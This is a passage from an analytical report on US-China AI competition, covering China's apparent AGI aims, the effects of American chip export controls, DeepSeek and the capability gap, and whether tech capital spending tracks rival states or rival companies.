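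The Wire China essay, which Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh wrote with the researcher Kristy Loke, adds that most of China's influential policy advisers doubt that AGI is imminent. They regard today's methods as a promising step towards AGI but probably not enough to reach it. The essay found no sign of a Manhattan Project-type investment. Ó hÉigeartaigh also wrote *The Most Dangerous Fiction*, so the two essays should not count as independent support.

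Efficiency is the weakest part of Chan's contrast. A lab that can train a good model with fewer chips can also train a better one with the chips it has, so efficiency helps a country pursue AGI as much as it helps it build cheap applications. Adoption and robotics are better evidence of a different aim, because they use money and engineers that an all-out attempt to build AGI would need.

The Chinese government's actions are better evidence of its aims than its statements. AEI's *China's AI Strategy* (2025) reports that Harry Krejsa of Carnegie Mellon University, questioning a panel in Washington, said he would find even a slim American lead "nearly intolerable" if he were Xi and believed what the American laboratories were saying. China has not acted as if it sees the lead that way. Chan reports that after Washington loosened its controls on Nvidia's H200 chips, Beijing limited imports to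 protect Chinese chipmakers. A government that expected AGI within a few years would probably have taken every chip it could get, unless it was sure that Washington would soon cut off the supply again.

Several Chinese company leaders name AGI as their aim. Liang Wenfeng of DeepSeek has said, "Our destination is AGI." Yang Zhilin, the chief executive of the start-up Moonshot AI, called AGI "the only meaningful thing to do in the next 10 years". Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, described it as his company's ultimate goal. He argued that wages make up about half of the world's economic output, so a system that could do most human work would create the world's largest industry. But Baidu's Robin Li has said that today's best AI is far from AGI and that nobody knows how to reach it.

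These men run the laboratories that train China's strongest models, so their ambitions matter. They also have to impress investors and recruits, as their American counterparts do, and they do not control the state's money. Their statements show that some Chinese companies are trying to reach AGI, but are poor evidence that the government is.

The best evidence from the government's own words is a 2023 Politburo statement, issued shortly after ChatGPT became popular, that stressed developing *tongyong rengong zhineng*. ChinaTalk's Skeptic says this was the first time the top leaders had used the term. It can mean either AGI or general-purpose AI, a system that does many tasks without necessarily matching people at them. A couple of months later, a *People's Daily* article explained the term in the second, more modest sense.

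Officials seem to have read it that way too. The Ministry of Industry and Information Technology made the subject a funding priority alongside the metaverse and humanoid robots, and the projects it described were to have data centres with only 1,024 graphics chips by 2025. Even in early 2025, no Chinese company was building clusters of 100,000 chips, the scale American developers had reached.

The Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown University disagrees with this reading. It says China "has by no means de-emphasized its state-sponsored pursuit of AGI" and is backing several routes to it at once, including large language models like DeepSeek's, AI modelled on the brain, brain-computer interfaces, and embodied AI. CSET's *Chinese Critiques of Large Language Models* warns that Western developers have bet so much on language models that they may struggle to change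 course if the bet fails. CSET's *Wuhan's AI Development* describes AGI initiatives in the city that expose AI to practical problems, which is meant to help make it more general.

Much of the disagreement comes from how the two sides classify the same projects. Chan sees state funding for humanoid robots as a bet on manufacturing. CSET sees it as a possible path to AGI, because several leading Chinese scientists think a machine that learns from the physical world is the most likely to achieve an early form of AGI. Both descriptions could fit the same laboratory. CSET has good evidence that the state supports research towards AGI, but that evidence does not show that Chinese leaders expect AGI soon or would sacrifice other goals to get it first. Chan has good evidence that AGI is not the main purpose of national policy.

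The Chinese government gave AI companies more attention after DeepSeek's breakthrough. Within weeks, DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, had met both Premier Li Qiang and President Xi Jinping. But the most prestigious seats at the meeting with Xi went to hardware companies such as Huawei and the car maker BYD, and the government's next work report emphasised AI+ and the wide application of large models. The state-owned Bank of China announced a trillion yuan ($140 billion) of support for AI over five years, covering robotics, biomanufacturing and new materials as well as chips and models. The sum is large, but spreading it across so many industries seems poorly suited to a race to AGI.

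The plans could still conceal what the leaders want. ChinaTalk's Believer suggests that officials avoid talking of an AGI race so as not to alarm Washington, which would make sense if China hoped to build AGI first. But anyone who treats silence as a sign of a secret programme can treat open talk of AGI as a sign of one too, so no statement could count as evidence against it. Local authorities in Beijing, Anhui and Guangdong have also announced AGI initiatives, which is hard to reconcile with a national policy of secrecy.

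### An aim is not a result

CSIS agrees that the two countries are heading in different directions. But it argues that the contrast between AGI and applications obscures harder questions about how AI spreads through an economy, how well industrial policy works and how much capital is available. China may focus on adoption without being better at it than the United States.

The surveys that CSIS collected disagree about whether AI use is more widespread in China or the United States. One from July 2024 found that 83 per cent of Chinese organisations were using generative AI, against 65 per cent of American ones, although a slightly larger share of the American organisations had fully implemented it. A McKinsey survey of March 2025 found almost no difference, with 56 per cent in Greater China and 57 per cent in North America. Microsoft estimated in November 2025 that 26.3 per cent of working-age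 people in the United States used AI, against 15.4 per cent in China. The surveys cover different groups and define use differently, so no single one is enough to show which country is ahead.

China had about 2 million factory robots in operation in 2024, against fewer than 400,000 in the United States. The United States leads in cloud computing, which lets companies rent computing power instead of owning it. DigiChina's *Technology in China's 15th Five-Year Plan* cites a Chinese state-backed think tank's estimate that cloud use is about 28 per cent in China and 60 per cent in the United States. China's lower cloud use is a serious handicap to its aim of putting AI in every office and hospital.

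CSIS's objection also bears on China's motives. The Council on Foreign Relations says China is concentrating on the physical economy "by choice or by necessity", and it calls the Chinese argument that large language models are not the best path "self-serving". Export controls and a shortage of capital would push Chinese developers towards small, cheap models whatever their goals. If necessity explains most of the difference, China's aims could change once it has enough chips. Beijing's decision to limit imports of H200 chips suggests that the difference is at least partly a choice.

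### What would reveal a state AGI programme?

China's equivalent of the Manhattan Project was "two bombs, one satellite", the Mao-era programme to build nuclear weapons and a satellite. Xi has praised that kind of mobilisation in general terms. In early 2025, ChinaTalk judged that he had not applied it to AGI, and said that a radical centralisation of resources, together with a change of tone in public statements, could signal that he had.

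If the Chinese government were racing for a decisive lead in AI, some of the signs would be hard to hide. It would have to gather chips now scattered among many small, often underused clusters and connect them in a few very large data centres with enough electricity to run them. It would probably direct money and researchers to one or two laboratories. It might also stop Chinese companies from publishing their best models, because publishing them would give away the lead.

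A few developments in 2026 could be early signs of a national project to build frontier AI, but each has a simpler explanation. The new five-year plan gives the central government more control over where computing centres go. According to DigiChina's forum on the plan, this is meant to stop local officials from wasting money on data centres built to meet targets, often without checking demand or grid capacity. The planners also want companies to rent computing from large cloud providers, which would make better use of existing chips but would not dedicate them to one model. Chan told Congress that China had a "Manhattan Project-like program", but he was talking about chips.

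According to reports in the summer of 2026, Beijing was considering export restrictions on advanced Chinese models. Leaders of Chinese laboratories told Asia Society that the government had not pressed them to close their models. Rebecca Arcesati of the Mercator Institute for China Studies thought it unclear whether the idea of restrictions came from concern about dangerous AI or from fear of leaking know-how. It could also be a response to the brief American suspension in June of foreigners' access to Anthropic's models. Actual restrictions combined with a concentration of chips would be a much stronger sign that China seeks the same goal as the United States than either would be alone.

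Xi's tone has changed a little. Arcesati noted that Xi's 2026 speech contained his first known reference to losing control of AI specifically, whereas he had previously raised this risk only for future technologies in general. In the speech, he also asked how people were "to get along with thinking machines". These remarks suggest he takes the possibility of very capable AI more seriously than before. They do not suggest that he wants to build it first, since he also recommitted China to open source in the speech, and Moonshot launched its powerful open-weight model Kimi K3 at about the same time. On the evidence available in 2026, a state programme to reach AGI before the United States looks unlikely.

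### Competing at the frontier without aiming at AGI

A government that wants AI only for useful applications still has reason to want very good general-purpose models, even if it doesn't believe in AGI. A factory robot that follows spoken instructions needs a model that understands speech, recognises objects and plans its movements, and a stronger model will make fewer mistakes. China's policy on AI in manufacturing, in CSET's translation, calls for applying three to five general-purpose large models deeply across the sector. Doing this requires frontier models, or something close to them.

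China also has security and commercial reasons to develop advanced AI. A state that expects to depend on AI will not want to rely on American companies that could cut off access. Its armed forces and cyber specialists will want the best tools available, and its companies will want foreign customers. Schaefer argues that the popularity of free Chinese models gives Beijing a chance to make other countries dependent on Chinese technology, if the models are good enough to attract developers. Chinese companies also compete with one another, and some of their founders are pursuing AGI whether or not the government is.

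Following closely may suit such a country better than leading. Chan put the best Chinese models several months or more behind the American ones in April 2026. A delay of a few months matters little to most factories and offices, and the follower avoids paying for the leader's failed experiments. Following is a bad position only if the first country to reach AGI gains a permanent advantage. Chinese leaders apparently do not expect that, or at least not soon. If they changed their minds, China's companies, engineers and growing chip industry would give them a base for a real race.

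Meanwhile, Americans may react as though the race had already begun. Samm Sacks, who attended the 2026 conference, wrote that Kimi K3 had caused a "firestorm among U.S. policymakers". The model's developer had a modest stand in Shanghai, where visitors could win free use of the model by following the company on social media.

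## Have American chip export controls slowed China or spurred it?

Export controls are rules that forbid the sale of listed goods abroad or allow it only under licence. Since 2022 the United States has used them to keep advanced AI chips, and the machines that make them, out of China. If the two countries set AI policy in response to each other, these controls are the most likely place to see it, because the United States designed them with China in mind and China has had four years to respond. American officials meant the controls to slow China down, but critics say they have done more to help it manage without American suppliers.

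### Controls and countermeasures, 2022 to 2026

The Chinese government launched its largest chip programme in 2014 and 2015, aiming for domestic producers to supply 70 per cent of the country's chips by the end of 2025. CSIS's *China’s Localization Drive in Semiconductors Gains Impetus from Allied Chip Export Controls* puts public spending on the programme at about $150 billion. The main American programme, the CHIPS and Science Act of 2022, authorised about $52.7 billion.

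The main American controls date from 7 October 2022, when the Commerce Department restricted sales of advanced AI chips, computers that contain them and chipmaking equipment, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023). Nvidia responded with the H800, a chip for the Chinese market that stayed within the new limits. In October 2023 the department tightened the limits enough to cover the H800. Beijing reportedly told Chinese companies to buy domestic chips and equipment even when foreign ones were better. CSIS reports that in 2024 the industry ministry also told telecom operators to remove all foreign chips from their networks by 2027.

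In December 2024 the Biden administration added 140 organisations to its trade blacklist, according to Kelley Drye's *Commerce Department Strengthens Export Controls Through New Interim Rules*. It also restricted exports of high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory that sits beside the processor in an AI chip. China responded the next day by banning exports to the United States of gallium, germanium and antimony, which manufacturers need for chips and weapons. It later suspended the ban as part of a trade truce.

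The Trump administration has both tightened and loosened the controls. In 2025 it began to require licences for the H20, a chip that Nvidia sold mainly to China, and Nvidia had to write off billions of dollars of inventory. By August Trump had authorised licensed sales. But Chinese officials and state media warned Chinese companies against relying on American chips, according to *Why Export Controls Work* (2025), from the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a Washington think tank that favours a hard line on China.

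Trump went further in December 2025, after meeting Xi Jinping, and said that approved Chinese customers could buy the much stronger H200. In January 2026 the Commerce Department stopped presuming that it would refuse such sales and began to judge each application separately. Under the new rule (Federal Register, 2026), the exporter must show that American customers will not have to wait longer for their own chips, an independent American laboratory must test the shipments, and the buyer must screen its own customers so that no blacklisted party can use the chips remotely. Sales of a chip to China and Macau may not exceed half of its sales in the United States, so China can get at most a third of the two countries' combined supply. American companies can also buy newer chips that the rule does not cover, so China would remain behind in compute even if every application succeeded.

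Chinese buyers then faced restrictions from their own government. *US licenses widen Nvidia H200 access in China, but shipments remain minimal* (Li, 2026) reports that more of them had American licences by July 2026, but deliveries were still negligible. In November, about 600,000 H200s were sitting in Hong Kong because Beijing would not approve large imports, according to CNA's *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval*. A few big internet companies had received about 10,000 each. American export rules treat Hong Kong as part of China, so the chips had already passed the American controls.

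The 600,000 figure comes from two unnamed people and is hard to reconcile with Nvidia's accounts. That many chips would cost well over $10 billion, but Nvidia reported only $2.4 billion in licensed sales of this generation of chips to China in the quarter to late October. It told investors on 17 November that it had stopped shipping them. The Straits Times' *Nvidia stops selling AI chips to China despite US approval* notes that the company gave no reason.

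By then Washington had also restricted Chinese companies' access to computing power abroad. They had been able to rent it from a data centre in, say, Malaysia without importing any chips. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) recounts that the Commerce Department used to advise that its rules did not cover such services. Under a rule in force since 19 November 2026, suppliers need a licence to send advanced chips to any data centre worldwide that gives Chinese companies access to a large amount of computing power. VOA's *US moves to restrict China's remote access to advanced SI chips* puts the threshold at about 330 of Nvidia's more advanced chips, far fewer than are needed to train a frontier model. Data centres that already exceed it have 90 days to obtain a licence. Chips bound for Singapore, Malaysia, Indonesia, Thailand or Brazil now need a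 licence too, because officials consider these countries likely places for smugglers to divert them.

China's Commerce Ministry threatened countermeasures but did not name any, according to Global Times' *China strongly opposes US restrictions on remote access to advanced semiconductors* (2026). Xi gave Trump a warm welcome in Shenzhen later that week. NDTV's *Xi Jinping Leans On Trump As China Seeks To Contain Chip War* quotes an economist who thought Beijing now had to negotiate "night and day" and hold off on restricting rare earths, its strongest weapon. The suspension of the mineral ban was due to end later that month.

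The United States and China have reacted to each other's moves, but they have not escalated steadily. Washington tightened its controls, loosened them and tightened them again, while Beijing pursued self-sufficiency throughout. Several of the American steps were responses to companies rather than to the Chinese state. The 2023 rules covered a chip that Nvidia had designed to comply with the 2022 rules, and the 2026 rule stopped Chinese companies from renting chips they could not buy. Domestic politics also played a part. Rush Doshi, who worked on China policy in Biden's White House, attributed the November rule to the controversy that had just led Jensen Huang to leave as Nvidia's chief executive.

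### Have the controls speeded up China's chip industry?

CSIS thinks the controls have spurred China's chip industry, partly by bringing it customers. For decades the Chinese government urged companies to buy Chinese chips, but they resisted because foreign ones were better. After 2022, any company that relied on foreign chips had to consider that it might lose its supply. CSIS argues that this fear led companies to buy Chinese chips when years of subsidies had not.

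The sharpest change has been in chipmaking equipment. Before the controls, Chinese equipment makers had about 10 to 15 per cent of their home market. Their share rose to 25 per cent in 2024 and 35 per cent in 2025, above the government's 30 per cent target. In AI chips, the market research firm TrendForce expects Chinese producers to have half of the home market in 2026. Alibaba has reportedly delivered more than 100,000 of its Zhenwu 810E chips, which it compares to Nvidia's H20. Engineers in Shenzhen have reportedly built a machine for extreme ultraviolet lithography, the method used to print the finest circuits. The Dutch company ASML has a monopoly on these machines.

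Some of this is less impressive than it sounds. Nvidia weakened the H20 to satisfy American rules, so matching it is a modest achievement. CSIS thinks much of the new equipment is probably used to make older kinds of chip. Chinese producers met only about 30 per cent of domestic demand for chips of all kinds in 2025, less than half the 70 per cent target.

CSIS also compares only the periods before and after the controls, which cannot show how much the controls contributed. A chip factory takes years to plan, build and bring up to standard, so money the government committed in the 2010s would have raised these shares in the 2020s anyway. The same problem affects the evidence that the controls did harm. CSIS notes that China's chip output fell by 9.8 per cent in 2022, but the controls began that October, so they can explain only a small part of the year's fall.

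FDD rejects the idea that the controls set off China's drive for self-sufficiency, pointing to the national chip fund of 2014, the Made in China 2025 plan of 2015 and every five-year plan since. FDD is right about the order of events, but CSIS also calls the drive long-standing. The controls could still have made China try harder to build its own chip industry.

FDD has a better argument about quantity. Chinese companies have weaker chips, so they need more of them, and more electricity and space, to do the same work. Chinese chips also have slower memory, slower links between chips and less mature software, which make it harder to train a large model. CSIS concedes that the controls slowed the deployment of large AI models in the short term and have kept Chinese factories from getting beyond the 7-nanometre generation, which is several generations behind the best. The two disagree mainly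 about how long the American advantage will last. CSIS expects China to catch up with the help of its new customers, while FDD expects a lack of machines and memory to hold it back.

The events of 2026 offer a partial test of both. In 2025 FDD predicted that Beijing would not let Chinese companies become dependent on American chips even if Washington offered them, and the chips held in Hong Kong support that prediction. FDD also warned that Chinese companies would use any loosening to stockpile American chips, which they might have done if their own government had not stopped them.

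The evidence gives less support to CSIS's argument about customers, at least for AI chips. Chinese internet companies still badly want Nvidia's products. By the end of October 2026, a server with eight H200s cost more than 6 million yuan ($900,000) on the unofficial market in China, about three times the price a year earlier. ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent had ordered more than 3 million of a less powerful Nvidia card that American rules allow, at a list price of over $35 billion. Chinese officials had reportedly told several internet companies that they could buy limited numbers of H200s for training models but should prioritize Chinese chips for inference (running trained models). The pressure to buy Chinese AI chips therefore seems to come mostly from the state.

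The state's motives are harder to determine. Beijing kept pushing for self-sufficiency even after Washington loosened the controls. The push may never have depended on them, as FDD believes. Or the controls may have convinced Chinese leaders that Washington could cut them off at any time, and no later concession could undo that. The second explanation seems at least as likely, because Washington blocked the H20 and released it again within a year, which suggests an unreliable supplier.

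### Did Chinese developers turn to open models?

A country short of chips can also try to get more out of the ones it has. Jin, Kunievsky and colleagues (2026), in *U.S. Technological Containment and the Rise of China's Open AI Ecosystem*, looked for this response among programmers. Open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download, appeal to people who fear losing access to foreign technology, because they can run and adapt the models on their own machines.

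Their main evidence is an event study, which checks whether data change around the date of an event. The four events were the signing of the CHIPS and Science Act on 9 August 2022 and the export controls of October 2022, October 2023 and December 2024. They used data from GitHub, a website where programmers share code, and counted how often each week developers "forked" a repository, or made their own copy of a project's files. They measured changes relative to the week before each event.

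Around the four dates, weekly forks of repositories related to language models rose by 0.143 per repository in the China-associated series, or about one extra fork a week for every seven repositories. In the US-associated series, the rise was 0.012, or one for every 83. The key estimate is the difference, 0.131, because subtracting one series from the other removes anything that raises both equally, such as a worldwide burst of interest in AI. The researchers also compared these repositories with others unrelated to language models, to rule out a general rise in Chinese activity on GitHub.

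The method depends on identifying Chinese forks correctly, which is its weak point. Jin and colleagues assigned each fork to a country by the hour of the day. They put forks from hours 0 to 17 in the China-associated series, which therefore covers 18 of the 24 hours, and later ones in the US-associated series. GitHub's public records use Universal Time. If the researchers used it too, their China-associated series includes the whole working day in India and most of Europe, as well as the morning in New York.

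A longer window also catches more forks. If forking rose evenly around the clock and around the world, the first series would rise three times as much as the second without any special response from China. It actually rose about twelve times as much, so the longer window cannot explain the whole difference. But it is unclear how much of the rest comes from Chinese developers.

The study's dates also make its results harder to interpret. The CHIPS Act is mainly a subsidy law, although Jin and colleagues find the largest differences around the export controls, as their explanation would predict. DeepSeek released its V3 model on 26 December 2024, less than four weeks after the December controls and within the study's five-week window. Chinese programmers would have wanted to try it even without the controls. Forking a repository also takes only a click, and many developers never do anything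 with their forks.

The study's second piece of evidence is that, after the controls of October 2022, China published more papers relative to the US on compressing models, saving memory and running AI on small devices. But the comparison uses the number of papers rather than their share of each country's output. Chinese AI research was growing quickly overall, so China would have gained ground in most topics, including those unrelated to scarce chips. A turn to open and efficient models is a plausible response to the controls, and the researchers claim only that their results are consistent with it, but the case for a causal effect is still weak.

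### DeepSeek and the size of the gap

Both sides cite DeepSeek. Its R1 model convinced many people in January 2025 that the controls had failed. According to Jin and colleagues, DeepSeek trained V3 and R1 on H800s, which Nvidia designed to comply with the first controls. FDD says instead that the company relied on the older A100, which Nvidia sold in China before the controls, or on chips rented abroad. DeepSeek's technical report on V3 lists 2,048 H800s, which supports Jin and colleagues, though the company could have used other chips for earlier experiments.

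On either account, DeepSeek used American chips, so R1 is poor evidence that China can do without them. The H800 computes about as fast as the chip it replaced but exchanges data with other chips more slowly, and DeepSeek's engineers worked around this. A good laboratory could therefore come close to the frontier under the first version of the controls. The current controls are tighter, and FDD reports that Chinese technology founders name them, rather than a lack of money or engineers, as the main constraint on their progress.

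Recent estimates of the performance gap between American and Chinese models are fairly small. In May 2026 Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress, put open-weight models about four months behind closed ones. This roughly indicates the gap between the countries, because many of the strongest open-weight models are Chinese and the leading closed ones are American. However, some open models are American, and some Chinese companies keep their best models to themselves. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, compared the countries more directly in July 2026, but only on cyber tasks. It found two Chinese models to be 4 to 7 months behind.

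Measuring what the controls have achieved would require knowing how far behind China would have been without them, which these figures do not show. If Chinese laboratories would otherwise have caught up, the controls may account for the whole gap. If American laboratories would have led by four months anyway, because they had more money and an earlier start, the controls may have achieved very little. If Chinese developers rely on distillation, the performance gap would also stay small even if the gap in compute were large.

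The compute gap is probably much larger, though secrecy and smuggling make it hard to measure. By November 2026, several Chinese internet companies had each received about 10,000 H200s, roughly a tenth of the size of the clusters that American developers were already building in early 2025. High prices on the unofficial market also suggest a serious shortage. With fewer chips, a laboratory can train fewer models, try fewer ideas and serve fewer customers. Comparing each country's best model may reveal little of this.

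### How both effects can hold at once

Export controls could slow China's AI developers while helping its chipmakers, as a hypothetical example shows. Suppose Chinese companies obtain 120 units of compute a year, 100 from American chips and 20 from Chinese ones. Controls then cut the American supply to 40, and the shortage encourages Chinese chipmakers to double their output to 40. The Chinese share of the market rises from 17 to 50 per cent, but the total falls from 120 to 80, so AI developers have a third less compute than before. Even if Chinese output had not grown, its share would have risen to a third because the American supply fell.

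CSIS concentrates on the share and FDD on the total, so both can be right about the years since 2022. In this example, the controls have so far added 20 units of Chinese output and removed 60 units of American supply, and they backfire only if the added output exceeds the lost supply. With more customers, Chinese chipmakers may improve faster every year, and the extra output could eventually pass 60. That depends on whether they can make advanced chips in large numbers without foreign machines and memory, which they had not done by late 2026.

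The controls have probably left Chinese AI developers with less compute and made China's drive for its own chips more urgent. The first effect is better supported because a shortage shows up in prices, while judging the second requires guessing what Beijing would have done without the controls. How much the controls have affected the quality of China's best models is much less certain. In 2026 the shortage also became partly China's choice. If 600,000 H200s really are waiting in Hong Kong, Beijing could ease the shortage considerably by letting them in.

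## Does AI spending follow rival countries or rival companies?

Companies such as Amazon and Tencent provide most of the money in frontier AI and decide how much they spend on data centres, although governments can restrict the sale of chips. If rivalry between the two states drove this spending, companies in one country should spend more after the other gains ground. There is little sign that American companies have done so. Chinese companies' spending seems to depend mainly on how many chips they can get.

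### Counting the money

The largest sums are capital expenditure, meaning spending on long-lived assets, here mostly data centres and chips. After the first quarter of 2026, Alphabet (Google's parent company), Amazon, Microsoft and Meta planned to spend a combined $725 billion over the year, 77 per cent more than the $410 billion of 2025, according to Tom's Hardware's *Skyrocketing component prices push Big Tech capex to record $725 billion* (2026). In October, *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026) put the plans at a similar $720 billion to $740 billion, by which time the four companies had spent more than $515 billion.

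Some of this spending has little to do with AI. Amazon's cloud division accounted for only $51.1 billion of the $78.7 billion the company spent in the third quarter.

In the same quarter, Tencent spent 81.4 billion yuan, according to Reuters' *Tencent Q3 revenue growth slows, cloud unit benefits from AI demand*. Alibaba spent 50.5 billion yuan, according to The Straits Times' *Alibaba tops revenue estimates on AI cloud growth*. Their combined spending was about $20 billion, a little less than a tenth of the four American companies' total. ByteDance, which owns TikTok, is private and publishes no comparable accounts, so the Chinese total leaves out one of the country's biggest chip buyers.

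The gap looks much wider in the most often quoted figures, those for private investment. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) gives $285.9 billion for the United States in 2025 and $12.4 billion for China, a ratio of 23 to 1. These figures cover private financing, such as venture capital, for AI companies that have raised more than $1.5 million since 2013. They exclude what established companies spend from their own revenue. This omission distorts the Chinese figure far more than the American one. Alibaba and Tencent spent more in one quarter of 2026 than the private investment Stanford HAI counted in China for all of 2025.

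The figures also leave out state money. Chinese governments run investment funds, called "guidance funds", that are supposed to both earn a return and serve the state's priorities. Stanford HAI cites an estimate that these funds put $184 billion into AI companies between 2000 and 2023. Since 2013, private investors have put $757.3 billion into American AI companies and $131.8 billion into Chinese ones, a ratio of almost 6 to 1. Adding the guidance funds to the Chinese side reduces the ratio to about 2.4 to 1, though this comparison is crude because the periods differ and any estimate of state funding over 24 years is necessarily rough.

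Stanford HAI counts about $20.4 billion in US federal AI contracts and grants from 2013 to 2024. This total is not strictly comparable to guidance fund spending, because contracts pay for services while guidance funds buy shares in companies.

| | United States | China |
|---|---|---|
| Private AI investment, 2025 | $285.9 billion | $12.4 billion |
| Growth on 2024 | 160% | 32% |
| Capital expenditure, July to September 2026 | over $210 billion (four companies) | about $20 billion (Alibaba and Tencent) |
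| Growth on a year earlier | 84% | about 200% |
| State money for AI | $20.4 billion in contracts and grants, 2013–2024 | $184 billion from guidance funds, 2000–2023 |

The AI Index puts Google's capital expenditure in 2025 at more than $150 billion, which is probably too high. Angelo (2026) reported in February that Alphabet planned to double its spending to nearly $185 billion, which implies about $92 billion for 2025. Fitzgerald's quarterly figures also support the lower number.

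### Before and after DeepSeek

DeepSeek's release of R1 on 20 January 2025 is the best available test of whether American companies respond to China, because many people had not expected a Chinese model to be so strong.

Some of the biggest American commitments came too early to be a response to DeepSeek's R1. Chan contrasts Alibaba's plan to invest $53 billion over three years with the roughly $80 billion that Microsoft spent in 2025 alone. But the Microsoft post he cites is dated 3 January 2025, so the figure was a plan made before R1 came out. OpenAI, SoftBank, Oracle and the investment company MGX announced Stargate, a data-centre project of $100 billion to $500 billion, on 21 January, one day after R1's release and six days before DeepSeek's app topped Apple's American download chart. They must have begun arranging a project of that size before R1 came out.

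The companies could still have raised their later budgets because of R1. Whether spending growth accelerated depends on which figure is used for 2024. Goldman (2026), in *Big Tech hyperscalers will spend $700 billion on AI infrastructure this year*, puts the four companies' 2024 total at just over $200 billion, which means that spending roughly doubled in 2025 and the 77 per cent growth planned for 2026 is a slowdown. Fitzgerald's figures imply a 2024 total of about $250 billion, perhaps because he counts some leases. On those figures, spending grew by about 64 per cent in 2025, and the plans for 2026 are a modest acceleration.

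Higher prices explain most of that acceleration. Microsoft attributed $25 billion of its budget to higher memory and chip prices, and Meta cited the same price increases when it raised its forecast by $10 billion. Without that $35 billion, planned growth in 2026 would be 68 per cent, close to the 64 per cent growth in 2025.

So American spending seems to have stayed roughly on its existing path. But two annual growth rates are very little evidence, and R1 could have had opposing effects that partly cancelled out. It gave American companies a stronger competitor, but it also seemed to show that a good model needed fewer chips, which was a reason to spend less. JPMorganChase's *Beyond the Benchmarks* (2026) concludes that DeepSeek "did not change the underlying competition" but revealed how much of it people had missed. That conclusion fits the figures, though it is a bank's judgment rather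 than a measurement.

Moonshot's Kimi K3 offers a second, weaker test. It alarmed policymakers in Washington in July 2026, yet the four companies' combined guidance for the year fell slightly between July and October. Microsoft cut its plan by $5 billion because outside suppliers were late delivering capacity, while Meta raised the bottom of its range by the same amount. A company cannot easily change its budget that late in the year, so a reaction might only appear in 2027, when the companies have already said they will spend considerably more.

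### What companies tell their investors

Executives explain their companies' spending to analysts on quarterly earnings calls. In the passages Fitzgerald quotes from Amazon's and Google's calls in October 2026, nobody mentions China. Amazon's executives talked about customers who want to run their software in the company's data centres and called AI "a once in a lifetime opportunity". They expected the cloud division to grow by more than 40 per cent in both 2027 and 2028. Fitzgerald also counts how often each company said "superintelligence" and finds no uses by Amazon or Google.

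Signed contracts are better evidence of demand for AI than enthusiasm is. The value of Google's outstanding cloud contracts nearly doubled in a few months, from $240 billion to $460 billion in early 2026, according to Tom's Hardware's *Big Tech's AI spending plans reach $725 billion*.

Fear of domestic rivals is harder to find in executives' own words, since few will tell shareholders that they are spending because a competitor is. Analysts are more direct. In *Big Tech's Unprecedented $725 Billion Bet on AI Infrastructure in 2026*, Daniel Newman of the research firm Futurum said all four companies understood that underinvesting was a much larger risk than overspending. A company that believes this will keep building as long as the others do, even without a foreign rival.

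Earnings calls are a biased source because companies choose the arguments most likely to persuade their audience. Executives talk about returns because analysts want to hear about them, while in Washington the same industry talks about China, as OpenAI did in its submission on the AI Action Plan. I give the calls somewhat more weight because shareholders can sue a company that misleads them about its business, but executives could still have motives they chose not to mention.

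Spending to meet customer demand can also be part of a race. Many of the cloud companies' largest customers are AI developers, which rent computing power to outdo one another. OpenAI, for example, has signed a five-year contract with Oracle worth $300 billion. If OpenAI wants that much computing power because it is racing Anthropic, Oracle's spending is part of the same race, even if Oracle is only meeting demand.

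Chinese companies give much the same reasons. Alibaba (2026) cites "strong and diverse AI demands across industries" and promises to focus on the return on its capital. The Standard's *Tencent Q3 adjusted profit down 5.7pc* (2026) reports that Tencent has been paying in advance for compute to improve its models, run its WorkBuddy agent and serve cloud customers. According to *Chinesischer KI-Boom*, by the Swiss news agency AWP, Alibaba's compute rental business has boomed because Chinese developers are trying to catch up with OpenAI and Anthropic. Demand for compute in China therefore comes partly from rivalry with American companies, rather than with the American state.

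### What moves Chinese spending

Tencent's spending fell in the third quarter of 2025, while American companies were on their way to a record year. It should have risen if Chinese companies simply followed American ones. 东方财富网's *腾讯第三季度资本开支同比增长超500% 国产算力链迎战略机遇期* (2026) gives Tencent's spending for the first nine months of 2026 as 166.2 billion yuan, about 179 per cent more than a year earlier. Working back from this gives an average of about 23 billion yuan a quarter in the first half of 2025 and 13 billion in the third quarter. Tencent said at the time that a shortage of chips was holding back its cloud business.

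Tencent's spending then rose more than sixfold in a year, to 81.4 billion yuan in the third quarter of 2026. That increase probably exaggerates the trend. In Yicai Global's *Tencent’s Capex to Remain at Peak Levels Through 2027* (2026), Tencent executive James Mitchell called recent payments abnormally high and said prepayments would fall now that the company had secured long-term contracts. Still, Tencent spent little when chips were scarce and paid in advance when it could secure them, which suggests it was responding more to chip supply than to a rival's budget.

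The American rule of November 2026 on renting computing power abroad is an unusually clean test of what drives AI spending, because pressure from the United States increased suddenly while Chinese demand stayed strong. Within days, Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, told analysts the company might lower its long-term target for computing capacity and its overall investment plan (饶, 2026, *云业务利润倍增、千问百亿投入，阿里Q3资本开支504.77亿*). In September, Alibaba had promised more than 20 gigawatts of data centres by 2032. Wu still expected spending to be heaviest in 2027 and the first half of 2028, so any cut would come later.

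Tencent's president, Martin Lau, said the rule "sets everyone back in China", according to CNA's *Chinese tech firms fear AI hits from US curbs after Nvidia fallout*. But Tencent expects to keep spending at around its peak level through 2027, and its executives think the rule will speed up the development of Chinese chips.

In Richardson's equations, a rival's effort always raises one's own, but American pressure may lower Alibaba's total spending while directing more of it to Chinese suppliers. According to HK01's *阿里巴巴業績會｜擬下調算力目標及資本開支 押注平頭哥國產算力*, Wu expects 2027 and 2028 to be the two tightest years for compute in China, and expects Alibaba to train its models mainly on its own chips in those years. If Chinese companies buy every suitable chip they can get during such a shortage, their spending will follow the supply whether they are racing the Americans, racing each other or not racing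 at all, so it will be hard to infer their motives from it.

Money is the other limit. The Straits Times' *Alibaba’s AI ambitions face steep challenge in US chip controls* puts Alibaba's market value at $216 billion, only slightly more than the capital expenditure Alphabet plans for this year. In the third quarter, Alibaba spent 34.5 billion yuan more than it took in, and in August it sold $10 billion of new shares to pay for data centres.

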